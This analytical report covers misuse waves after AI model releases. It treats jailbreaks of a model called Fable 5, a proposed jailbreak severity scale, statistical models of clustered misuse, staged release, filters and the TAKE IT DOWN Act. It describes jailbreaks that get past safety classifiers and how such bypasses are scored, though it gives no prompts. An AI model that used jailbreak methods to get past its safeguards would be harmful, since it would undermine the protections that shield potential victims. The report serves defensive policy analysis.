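Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases Fable 5 might reveal some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block other techniques.

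The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests. Users had already complained at launch that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests were blocked, but even a small increase could affect many people. If users sent 10 million harmless coding requests a day, blocking an extra 0.1% would stop 10,000 of them.

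From the start, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably safe, so that a jailbreak would have to get through this "safety margin" before reaching anything dangerous. It called the jailbreaks reported so far minor because they had unlocked only behaviour within or near that margin. A more serious jailbreak would unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours.

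The drawback is that the company decides where the margin ends. Finding vulnerabilities is a routine part of repairing software but also a first step in attacking it, so an official could reasonably consider a request dangerous even if Anthropic thought blocking it was overcautious.

### Anthropic's proposed severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for judging such disagreements, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale covers only hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak gets points on four axes:

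| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | One vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
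| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the points sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if, for example, the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

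Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that discovered the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a major advantage. A model that did the same today would score zero because ordinary scanners now detect the flaw.

The score can therefore change quickly after a release. A model that can do more than any other available tool offers the largest capability gain in its first weeks, before competitors catch up. Discoverability can go from zero to the maximum in a day if someone posts the technique online. Publishing a powerful jailbreak is most harmful soon after launch, when testers also get the most attention for doing so.

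The Fable 5 jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on the scale if Anthropic is right that other models could do everything it unlocked, and higher if the government is right. To settle the dispute, the two sides would still need to test the technique on more targets and agree on which other models to use for comparison.

Comparing each model to its competitors can also understate the danger. If several companies released equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each jailbreak could score zero because attackers had alternatives, even though the companies had together made a dangerous ability easy to get. Anthropic had an obvious interest in an axis that supported its side of the argument, though almost any reasonable scale would include capability gain.

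### Did other people use the jailbreaks?

The reports on Grok 4 and GPT-5 describe successful tests but no crimes. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had told it of a concerning jailbreak of Fable 5 "that led to a harmful result", which covers only jailbreaks disclosed to the company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions reports that a Chinese group had accessed the model. Access alone doesn't show that the group used Amazon's technique or any other jailbreak.

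The best source would be the provider's logs, which researchers could search for a technique to count the separate accounts that used it each day before and after its publication. They would have to leave out the original testers and any journalists or security staff repeating the demonstration. Such a search should be possible for recent activity on Fable 5, because Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

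If hardly anyone used a jailbreak technique before it was published and thousands of people used it the next day, imitation would be the obvious explanation. The release itself would be a more likely trigger if many unconnected accounts had already found the technique in the first hours after the launch. Jailbreaks that testers reported privately would be a useful comparison, because an increase in attempts to use them couldn't come from people reading about them.

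People might make even thousands of copied jailbreak attempts mostly out of curiosity. To show harm, researchers would need to separate people who stopped after one forbidden answer from those who went on to work on a real target. For Fable 5, they would have to match a vulnerability in someone's conversation with a later break-in, and rule out that the attacker found it with another tool. Anthropic and the victim would probably have to investigate together, because Anthropic has the conversations and the victim has the evidence of the break-in.

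## How far a release synchronises unrelated misusers

Two people who have never met can misuse a model on the same day because both read about its launch that morning. Their acts are correlated even though neither influenced the other. Even if this correlation is far too weak to notice between any two people, it can cause very large swings in the total amount of misuse by a large group.

### What independence predicts

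Suppose each of N people has a probability p of misusing a tool on a given day. If they act independently, the daily total has an average of Np and a variance of Np(1 − p). The standard deviation, the typical distance of a total from the average, is the square root of the variance. As N grows, the standard deviation grows more slowly than the average, so the total varies less, in percentage terms, for a large group than for a small one.

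With 10,000 people and a daily probability of 0.001 for each, the average is 10 cases a day and the standard deviation is about 3.2. A day with 25 or more cases would come about once in 60 years.

The correlation ρ is 0 if one person's behaviour gives no information about another's, and 1 if everybody acts or nobody does. If every pair of people has the same correlation, the variance becomes

**variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

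The formula adds N individual variances of p(1 − p) and a further ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) derives it in a simplified form and uses it to show that ρ can't be lower than −1/(N − 1). For 10,000 people that limit is −0.0001. A large group can therefore synchronise strongly, but any tendency for its members to avoid each other's days must be very weak.

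### A worked example

In this invented example, one day in 50 is a launch day, when each of the 10,000 people has a 2% chance of misusing the tool. The chance on other days is lower than before, so that the average stays at 10 misusers a day.

| | All days alike | One day in 50 is a launch day |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person acts on an ordinary day | 0.1% | 0.061% |
| Chance that a person acts on a launch day | – | 2% |
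| Average cases on an ordinary day | 10 | 6 |
| Average cases on a launch day | – | 200 |
| Average cases over all days | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 27 |
| Correlation between two people | 0 | 0.007 |

The correlation is the variance of the daily probability, about 0.0000074, divided by p(1 − p), which gives 0.0074. The expression in square brackets is then about 75, so the variance of the daily count rises from 10 to about 750, and its standard deviation rises to 27.

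A correlation of 0.007 would be almost impossible to detect by watching two people. If one misuses the tool today, the chance that the other does so the same day rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. But among 10,000 people, these small effects add up across nearly 50 million pairs.

It isn't absurd to assume that misuse is 33 times as likely on a launch day as on an ordinary day, since Grok's daily output of images of all kinds rose by roughly 19 to 38 times during its surge.

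Suppose a team can handle 40 cases a day, four times the average. If misusers acted independently, the team would almost never fall behind. But launch days produce 40% of the cases while making up 2% of days. An average launch day therefore leaves the team with a backlog of about 160 cases, which takes about five ordinary days to clear.

A larger group doesn't smooth out these swings. If a million people acted independently, they would average 1,000 cases a day with a standard deviation of only 32, but launch days would raise the standard deviation to about 2,700.

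The average and the correlation don't determine how often the team is overwhelmed. *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, which deals partly with loans that default together, explains that many more conditions are needed to fix the whole distribution. The beta-binomial model, a common choice, lets the probability of success vary smoothly from one group of trials to the next. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (John, Bang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to medical trials, where each group is one patient's repeated comparisons of two treatments. If each day were a group, with the same average and correlation as in the launch-day example, the model would produce more than 40 cases on about 7% of days, compared with 2% in that example. The standard deviation is the same in both, so reporting it alone would miss this difference.

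### Adding imitation

Launch days make people act at the same time without any contact between them. Imitation needs a different model, in which each act makes further acts more likely for a while. Statisticians call this a self-exciting process, or a Hawkes process after Alan Hawkes, who introduced it. The expected rate of acts at time t is

**λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)**

Here λ₀ is the rate of acts that nobody prompted, tᵢ are the times of earlier acts, and φ describes how much each of them still raises the rate. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) explains the process as a population of immigrants and their descendants. An immigrant is an act with an outside cause, such as a launch. Each act directly prompts n others on average, and those prompt n more each, so one initial act leads to

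**1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)**

acts in total, including itself. This works only if n is below 1. At 1 or above, the expected total is infinite, which can't describe a real population for long because people lose interest or run out of others to influence.

| Acts directly prompted by each act (n) | Average total per initial act | Standard deviation of that total | Days for imitation to halve |
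|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 6.9 |

The last column assumes that the delay before someone copies an act is exponentially distributed, with a mean of one day. The standard deviations assume that the number of further acts each act prompts follows a Poisson distribution. When n is high, a few initial acts lead to very long chains while most lead to little or nothing.

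If a launch prompts 200 people to misuse a tool and n is 0.5, the eventual total is about 400. With n at 0.9, the total is 2,000, spread over several weeks. Small errors in n matter much more when n is close to 1, since going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total.

Imitation alone can also make daily totals swing widely. Over periods long enough to contain whole chains, the variance of a self-exciting process is 1/(1 − n)² times its average. The launch-day example had a variance 75 times its average, and a process with no launches would match that if n were about 0.88. The size of the swings is therefore not enough to distinguish a shared trigger from imitation. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) notes that bursts of cyberattacks can follow either the discovery of a flaw or the spread of malware from one system to another.

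### Reading the rise and the decline

The order of events is more informative than the size of the swings. Crane and Sornette fitted a self-exciting model to YouTube views collected over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or activity that looked random. The other 500,000 or so had bursts of views. Crane and Sornette sorted these videos by the share of their total views that came on their busiest day.

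The model includes a delay between hearing about a video and watching it. Most people watch soon, but some take weeks or months, and the chance of watching after a delay of t falls as 1/t^(1+θ). Imitation slows the overall decline in views because each late viewer can prompt others to watch.

| Cause of the burst | Growth before the peak | Share of views on the peak day | Predicted decline | Observed exponent | Day 10 as a share of day 1 |
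|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event, little imitation | Very little | 80–100% | 1/t^(1+θ) | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside event, strong imitation | Very little | 20–80% | 1/t^(1−θ) | 0.6 | 25% |
| Word of mouth | Substantial | 0–20% | 1/t^(1−2θ) | 0.2 | 63% |

A single value of θ, about 0.4, fits all three exponents, which is impressive for such a simple model. But sorting the videos by the share of their views that came on the peak day partly guarantees that the groups will decline at different speeds, since a video that gets 90% of its views in one day must fall quickly afterwards. The growth before the peak is a better test. When Crane and Sornette regrouped the videos by their rate of decline, those that declined most slowly had also grown the most before the peak, as the model predicts.

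The table can be applied to a misuse wave by comparing excess abuse on the tenth day with that on the first. If it has fallen to 4% of its initial level, imitation probably added little. If a quarter remains, people may have been prompting each other to misuse the model, although fitted rates of decline for single bursts are unreliable and the provider may have intervened. Combining the curves from many launches would make the fitted rates more reliable but would not separate out the effect of the provider's interventions.

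News coverage can also change how fast a wave declines, even when people don't imitate each other. *New Power Law Signature of Media Exposure* (2009) found that donations after the 2004 tsunami fell as 1/t^2.5, a rate at which the tenth day would have only 0.3% as many donations as the first. The paper attributes the rapid decline to continuous media attention, which presumably led people to donate promptly. A heavily covered launch could likewise produce a short wave because everyone who wanted to experiment did so at once. The speed of the decline would then reflect how quickly people acted as well as how little they imitated each other.

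### What happens when a software flaw becomes public

When a software flaw is publicly disclosed, as when a model is released, many people who don't know each other learn of a new opportunity on the same day. Disclosures are easier to study in one respect, because some attackers may already have been using the flaw, giving researchers a baseline above zero.

In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied such flaws with data from computers running Symantec's security software. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes how they listed malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched the download records of 11 million computers to find when each file had first appeared. If someone had downloaded a file before the flaw it exploited became public, the researchers had found a "zero-day" attack.

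They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in this way. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, averaging 312 days. Dumitraş gives a median of eight months in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* and points out that these durations are minimums, because the first recorded download may not have been the first attack. In 15 of the 18 cases, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers.

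After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. The number of malicious file variants recorded each day rose by between 183 and 85,000, depending on the flaw. Disclosure gave anyone the chance to exploit flaws that apparently only a few attackers had used before, and many people took it.

The 100,000-fold increase is the top of the range and counts different files, not different attackers. One person can produce many variants by repackaging the same attack. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase and think it more likely that other criminals reused the attacks in their own malware. Security companies also learn what to look for when a flaw is disclosed, so they may have linked more files to it once it was public. These 18 flaws had already proved useful to attackers, so they aren't typical.

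The study also tracked flaws that nobody was known to have exploited before disclosure. Of those that attackers later exploited, 42% were first attacked within 30 days of disclosure. The rest took longer, even though everyone learned of them at the same time. People still had to write a working attack and find a reason to use it. Misuse of a new image generator that anyone can use by typing a sentence should therefore be more closely synchronised than attacks on a new flaw, while a model that helps skilled attackers might lead to a slower rise in misuse.

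### Separating disclosures from contagion

In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) tried to measure how much of the clustering in cyberattacks comes from outside events. They fitted a self-exciting model to the 2,528 attacks that a public database recorded for 2021, then added the dates when flaws became public.

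| Outside events in the model | Flaws in 2021 | Estimated n | Average total per initial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.61 | 2.6 |
| Flaws linked to attacks in the database | 128 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| All flaws known to have been exploited | 175 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| All but the mildest published flaws | 17,829 | 0.36 | 1.6 |

The estimated share of attacks caused by earlier attacks was 61% when the model excluded the disclosures and 36% when it included the largest list of flaws. The estimates with that list imply that disclosures directly prompted another 29% of attacks and that the remaining 35% had neither cause.

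The same bias had already appeared in simulated data with a true n of 0.71. A model that ignored the outside events estimated n at 1.04, which would mean that attacks multiplied without limit, while a model that included them estimated 0.69.

The real-world result is less certain because flaws became public at nearly 49 a day. Disclosures that frequent may rise and fall with attacks for other reasons, such as weekends or busier periods in the security industry, and this would appear in the model as an effect of the disclosures. The fit did improve as the lists grew. Contagion also isn't quite the same as imitation here, since one attack can lead to another when malware spreads or the same gang strikes again.

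For studies of AI misuse, the direction of the bias matters more than the exact numbers. A researcher who fits a self-exciting model to daily abuse counts without including release dates will tend to mistake the effect of releases for imitation. Leaving out a viral news story would cause the same error.

A new law can also act as the outside event. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined a 4chan board where people request pictures. Of the sampled posts, 86.1% asked for fake sexual images of real people. After the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate imagery, passed, the board had more posts than a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other boards chosen to match its earlier trend. The difference disappeared by around 19 May 2025.

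The rise and return are consistent with a shared trigger, but the statistical evidence is modest. The board diverged more than the other nine, which gives a p-value of 0.1, the lowest possible in a comparison of ten boards. Its users could also see each other's requests, so imitation may have added to the total.

### When a few people look like a crowd

All these models treat each act as one person's decision, but most counts of AI abuse are of images, posts or files. Suppose only ten people make abusive images, and each posts a batch of 100 on one day in a hundred, chosen at random. The average is again 10 images a day. The standard deviation is 31, higher than in the launch-day example, although there was no release and nobody influenced anybody else.

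A researcher could tell the two cases apart by counting the people involved. About 200 people act on a launch day in the earlier example, whereas in this one a single person usually produces all the images on a day with 100.

That count is often unavailable. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied, anonymous users wrote most of the posts, though a small set of named accounts produced a fifth of the material. Requests don't depend on that small group. Three-quarters of the requests were for pictures of people who weren't celebrities, and the producers fulfilled 21.7% of these, compared with 25.2% of the requests for celebrities. Since the two rates are similar, the mix of pictures mostly reflects what people asked for.

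Even a count of people wouldn't show that they were unrelated. *It Takes a Forum* labelled 282,154 posts on another 4chan board by the poster's role, and one post could have several labels. It attributed 86% of the posts to "socializers" and 29% to people who generated images. Only 1.3% came from "educators", who gave instructions, but one clear guide can reach every reader. If a thousand members of such a forum tried a new model on the same evening, they would be more like one group reacting to a discussion than a thousand people deciding separately.

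Conversely, a single platform can make many misusers look like one to anyone counting accounts. Grok's images all appeared under one account, though thousands of users had requested them. A change on the platform, such as a filter that stops working at noon, can also synchronise results even when people's behaviour hasn't changed.

No public count of AI abuse tracks how many separate people attempt misuse across several unconnected communities. So the counts are stronger evidence that many acts of misuse can occur together after a release than that releases synchronise unrelated people.

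### Clustering and severe harm

Clustering is dangerous when people have to respond to each case quickly. Suppose a team can handle 40 cases a day and stops 90% of those it handles, and any case it doesn't stop on the day it arrives causes harm. Over 50 days with 10 cases each, 50 of the 500 cases cause harm. If one of those days is a launch day with 200 cases, and the other 300 are spread evenly over the remaining days, about 194 of the 500 cause harm, nearly four times as many. If the cases could safely wait five days, the launch would make little difference.

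For the most serious harms, the main concern may be whether even one attempt succeeds. Clustering alone doesn't increase that risk. If a fixed number of attempts each have the same independent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is the same whether they happen on one day or over a year.

If the number of attempts varies between periods around a fixed average, clustering can even reduce the chance of at least one success in a period. Many of the successes fall in the same few periods, which leaves more periods with none. Insurers know this effect from storms. *Modelling clustering of natural hazard phenomena* (Khare, Bonazzi and colleagues, 2015) examines 135 intense European windstorms over 39 years. The variance of the yearly number of storms was 1.39 times the average, whereas independent timing would make the two about equal. In the paper's clustered model, the chance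 of at least one storm above a given strength in a year was equal to or lower than in a model with independent storms.

Europe had four very strong storms in 1990. Such a year would occur less than once in 5,000 years under a model that treats storms as independent, and once in 500 to 1,000 years under one that lets them cluster. *Serial clustering of intense European storms* (Vitolo, Stephenson and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a region with a 15% chance of at least one damaging storm a year if storms are independent. If storms cluster moderately and their average number stays the same, that chance falls to about 12%, but the chance of three or more rises from 0.1% to 0.8%.

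The same reasoning applies to misuse. In an invented example, criminals average 500 attempts a month. In the steady case, they make 500 every month. In the clustered cases, they make 100 in nine months out of ten and 4,100 in the other.

| Normal chance that an attempt succeeds | Steady | Clustered | Clustered, with safeguards ten times as likely to fail during the burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 18% | 19% |
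| 1 in 100,000 | 0.50% | 0.49% | 3.5% |

Each percentage is the chance of at least one success in a month. When success is fairly likely, clustering halves that chance, because a burst of 4,100 attempts yields about four successes in the same month. Clustering hardly matters when success is very rare, because two successes are unlikely to fall in the same month anyway.

Weak safeguards during the burst raise the risk of the rare harm sevenfold, because 82% of all attempts happen in the months when the safeguards are weakest. They barely change the risk of the more common harm, because 4,100 attempts would almost certainly produce a success anyway. For catastrophic misuse, the most important feature of a launch wave is therefore how well the safeguards work during it.

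These calculations hold the average number of attempts constant, but a real release may increase it. People who would never have tried with an older model may try with a more capable one, which raises the risk whether or not their attempts cluster. The attempts also may not be independent, because a published method makes later attempts more likely to work.

### People who act together and models that fail together

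A release can synchronise people's attempts, and it also gives them all the same model. If the model has a flaw that a certain kind of request exploits, that request can work for everyone who sends it, apart from random variation in the replies. People share the impulse to misuse the model much less completely than copies of the model share the flaw. In the launch-day example, 98% of people did nothing even on launch day.

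Suppose a system has a 5% chance of containing a particular flaw. If 1,000 systems were built separately and their flaws were independent, about 50 would have it, with a standard deviation of 7. If the 1,000 systems are copies of one model, there is a 95% chance that none has the flaw and a 5% chance that all do. The average is still 50, but the standard deviation is 218. The correlation between copies is 1, compared with 0.007 between the people in the example.

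The difference affects what a developer can learn from testing. Observing 1,000 of 10,000 people on launch day gives a fairly good estimate of how the other 9,000 will behave. Testing 1,000 copies of a model with the same request shows how often that request works, including rare failures that a single try would miss, but not flaws that only other requests would trigger.

When the two kinds of correlation coincide, their effects multiply. On an ordinary day in the example, about six people try to misuse the tool. If its filter lets through 5% of attempts and each person tries once, about one attempt succeeds every three days. If 200 people try on launch day and a shared flaw lets through 50% of attempts, 100 succeed that day. A provider could use its logs to separate the two causes, because the number of people trying would have risen 33-fold and the success rate tenfold.

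## Measures that shrink or delay the wave, and how well they work

A provider can shrink a misuse wave by admitting fewer users, limiting how often each can use the model, or making each attempt at misuse less likely to succeed. If abuse begins anyway, a quick correction can shorten the wave. Governments and websites can also remove abusive images or punish the people responsible.

### Letting in fewer users at first

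In a staged release, a developer opens a model to more people, or publishes more capable versions, one step at a time. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions between February and November. OpenAI could delay the release of a larger version, but it couldn't take back copies that people had already downloaded.

In 2026, some developers restricted who could use their new hosted models. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could look for software flaws. In September, OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access.

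Releasing a model in stages can reduce the peak of a misuse wave without reducing total misuse. Suppose a million people want a new image tool, 1% of them will try to misuse it, and each of that 1% will make five attempts. At first, 20% of attempts succeed. The provider can admit everyone at once or in four equal groups.

| Invented case | Abusive images from each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 10,000 | 10,000 |
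| Four groups, filters unchanged | 2,500; 2,500; 2,500; 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Four groups, success rate halves each time | 2,500; 1,250; 625; 313 | About 4,700 |

Releasing a model to one group of users at a time reduces total misuse only if the provider improves its filters between groups. To do that, the provider needs early users who behave somewhat like the later ones. Vetted partners are safer than the general public, but the provider learns less from them about how the public will misuse the model.

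### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI model that can both find and fix software flaws as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and can release the model to the other two at once, give it to the defender some weeks early, or withhold it from both. The defender and attacker then race to patch or exploit up to three flaws over 48 weekly rounds.

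The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also study it to learn where the flaw was.

In each round, a player attempts one step. A step with probability κ of succeeding takes 1/κ weeks on average. Adding these averages for a single flaw, using the paper's estimates of κ and allowing one week for shipping, shows why a head start matters.

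| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks until an exploit is ready | Weeks until a patch ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the attacker gains more time than the defender. When only the defender gets Mythos Preview, the patch ships first on average, provided the head start lasts long enough. With the oldest models, the patch ships first even without a head start, so the defender's extra steps don't always let the attacker finish first. Users are still at risk after the patch ships because they take another nine weeks to install it, and a better AI model doesn't shorten that delay.

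In the full game, attacks became about 26% more frequent as both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, while the defender's losses hardly changed. Compared with releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, giving it to the defender 24 weeks early cut those losses by about a quarter and attacks by about a fifth.

There is some evidence that defenders can use such a head start. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview before its public release to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. It isn't known how many of those flaws attackers would have exploited.

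### How far to trust the 80–95% result

Landolt and colleagues also tested whether their result held under uncertainty about what each AI model could do, by drawing new values of κ 150 times for each of four transitions from one model to the next. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% of draws for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the step to Mythos Preview. The other two transitions fell in between. The figure was probably lowest for the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 because the two models are so similar, and early access to a barely better model gives the defender little advantage.

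These percentages depend on estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so they aren't the probability that early access would work best in reality. The researchers used the model because nobody has measured how often a defender or attacker completes each step in a week. GPT-5.1 played five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and based its estimates on benchmark results and developers' reports. For instance, the simulated panel put the weekly chance of writing a working exploit with Mythos Preview at 26%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

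The simulation uses the disagreement within this panel to measure the uncertainty in each estimate. But one model played all five roles, so they share the same training and the same errors. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how well AI can test patches, all five "experts" probably do too, and drawing new values around their average won't correct the mistake. Such an error would matter because the results depend most on the rates for writing and testing patches. Weekly records from organisations such as Mozilla would be a better source of estimates.

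The assumed loss to the developer from delaying release is another weak point. The researchers had no public data on it, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. They measured losses in units of one week's attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched, and assumed the developer loses 0.05 units for each week of delay. With a 24-week head start, the developer then loses 1.2 units and the defender avoids losing about 3.5. If the developer lost more than about 0.145 units per week, 24 weeks would be worse than immediate release, though a shorter head start could still be better. For Mythos Preview, early access remained best at every weekly loss they examined, so I have more confidence in the case for some head start than in its length.

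The game also assumes that attackers can't get the new model during the head start through a leak, a stolen account or a rival developer's release. It covers only software flaws. Someone whose photograph is on Instagram has no patch to install before an image tool launches, so the result has little bearing on the image abuse behind the largest measured surge, which was on Grok.

### What people do with the delay

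*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) says that a staged release gives society more time to adapt. It describes adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write phishing emails to a company's staff. The company can make the staff's contact details harder to find, train them to recognise such emails, and limit who can open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents so that stolen ones are less useful. If nobody takes these steps, a six-month delay only postpones the wave.

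Bernardi and colleagues give reasons to doubt that people will act in time. Society took decades to adopt measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Governments, companies and the public have to know about the risk, and some institution needs the money and staff to respond.

A company can't delay a capability forever by holding back its own model, because costs fall and a competitor may release a similar model first. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

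### Limiting attempts

A provider can cap the number of requests each person makes. If a filter lets through 5% of attempts, a limit of two attempts instead of ten cuts the chance of at least one success from 40% to about 10%.

Usage caps work best against people who make many attempts. They would probably have done little to shrink the Grok surge, because the users in Bouchaud's sample averaged only 2.4 images each. A cap low enough to stop them would have made the tool nearly useless for everyone else.

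Raising a usage cap can also have the same effect as releasing a new model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit at users' request. People then build far more capable automated agents with the same model, and some use them for political sabotage and to steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. This is a planning exercise, not evidence that caps work, but it shows why a provider should decide on exceptions before an emergency.

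### Filters and the harmless requests they block

A stricter filter stops more abusive requests, but it usually blocks more harmless ones too. How much that matters depends on how common abuse is at the time. In the following invented example, a filter stops 95% of abusive requests and blocks 1% of harmless ones.

| Out of 1 million requests | Abusive requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
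|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 1% abusive | 9,500 | 9,900 |
| During a wave, 20% abusive | 190,000 | 8,000 |

On an ordinary day, most of the requests the filter blocks are harmless, but during the wave it blocks 24 abusive requests for every harmless one. A provider could therefore justify a strict filter at launch and relax it as abuse declines. OpenAI did the opposite with cartoon characters in Sora 2, allowing them at launch and blocking them about a week later.

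Public evidence on how quickly filters improve is poor. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5's new filter covers only one technique, and the UK AI Security Institute's times for breaking safeguards come from different models. A provider could track one model's filters after launch by sending the model the same mix of abusive and harmless requests every week and publishing both error rates.

### Correcting a model after launch

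O'Brien and colleagues divide the process of correcting a released model into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. During preparation, a company decides what would trigger a restriction, who can order it, and what customers will use if the model goes offline. Its customer contracts should also allow it to restrict the model. Monitoring covers news reports and social media as well as the company's own logs. Some restrictions can start automatically, which helps when harm spreads too fast for managers to meet and decide, but false alarms then interrupt people's work.

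The value of a quick correction depends on how long the wave would have lasted anyway. Suppose abuse is highest on the day of release and the excess then halves every h days. A fix on day d that stops 90% of the remaining excess prevents this share of the total:

**share prevented = 0.9 × 2^(−d/h)**

| Days until the fix | Excess halves every 3 days | Every 7 days | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
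| 1 | 71% | 82% | 88% |
| 4 | 36% | 61% | 82% |
| 8 | 14% | 41% | 75% |
| 16 | 2% | 18% | 62% |

OpenAI took about eight days to tighten Sora 2's filters on characters and 16 days to pause videos of Martin Luther King Jr. If curiosity about a tool fades within days, a response on the sixteenth day prevents almost none of the abuse, but the provider has more time when a wave takes a week to build.

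Withdrawing a hosted model stops its misuse immediately, but it also breaks the products that depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could cause deaths in some industries and send customers to less cautious competitors. They suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to make companies more willing to withdraw a model.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, targets what people do with intimate images after they are made. It immediately became a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026).

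Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer-protection regulator, reminded 15 large companies of this duty shortly before it took effect. Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation (National Law Review, *Privacy Tip #492*, 2026). The FTC sent warning letters to several unnamed platforms as soon as enforcement began.

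The law would not affect much of a wave like Grok's. According to the National Law Review, it covers an AI image only if the image is intimate and looks authentic to a reasonable viewer, and an ordinary swimsuit photograph probably wouldn't count as intimate. Many of Grok's bikini pictures might therefore not be covered. A victim also has to find an image before requesting its removal, and someone can make a new one in seconds.

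### Did abuse move to other sites?

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro studied what happened around two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and a week later the forum MrDeepfakes closed after losing a service provider. The researchers followed three other websites through September and compared the sites' sections for fakes with weighted mixes of their other pornographic sections.

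| Section | Average weekly difference | Sections in the test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan's request board, posts | +3,294 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Website A, fakes, posts | +737 | 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes, new contributors | +111 | 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated", posts | +103 | 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated", new contributors | +11 | 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes", posts | +17 | 43 | 0.54 |
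| Website B, "Celebrities", posts | −65 | 48 | 0.17 |

The researchers calculated the p-values by repeating the analysis as if each of the other sections had been the affected one. If neither event had any effect and the ten 4chan boards were interchangeable, the request board would still have had a one in ten chance of diverging most, so the fact that it did is weak evidence, however large the increase. The results for Website A and the "AI-generated" section of Website B are statistically stronger because the researchers had more sections to compare them with.

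The 4chan figure also counts posts, not requests. The board averaged about 12 posts per thread, so 3,294 extra posts would amount to roughly 280 extra threads a week. The increase in posts is still large, at about a third of the board's weekly average.

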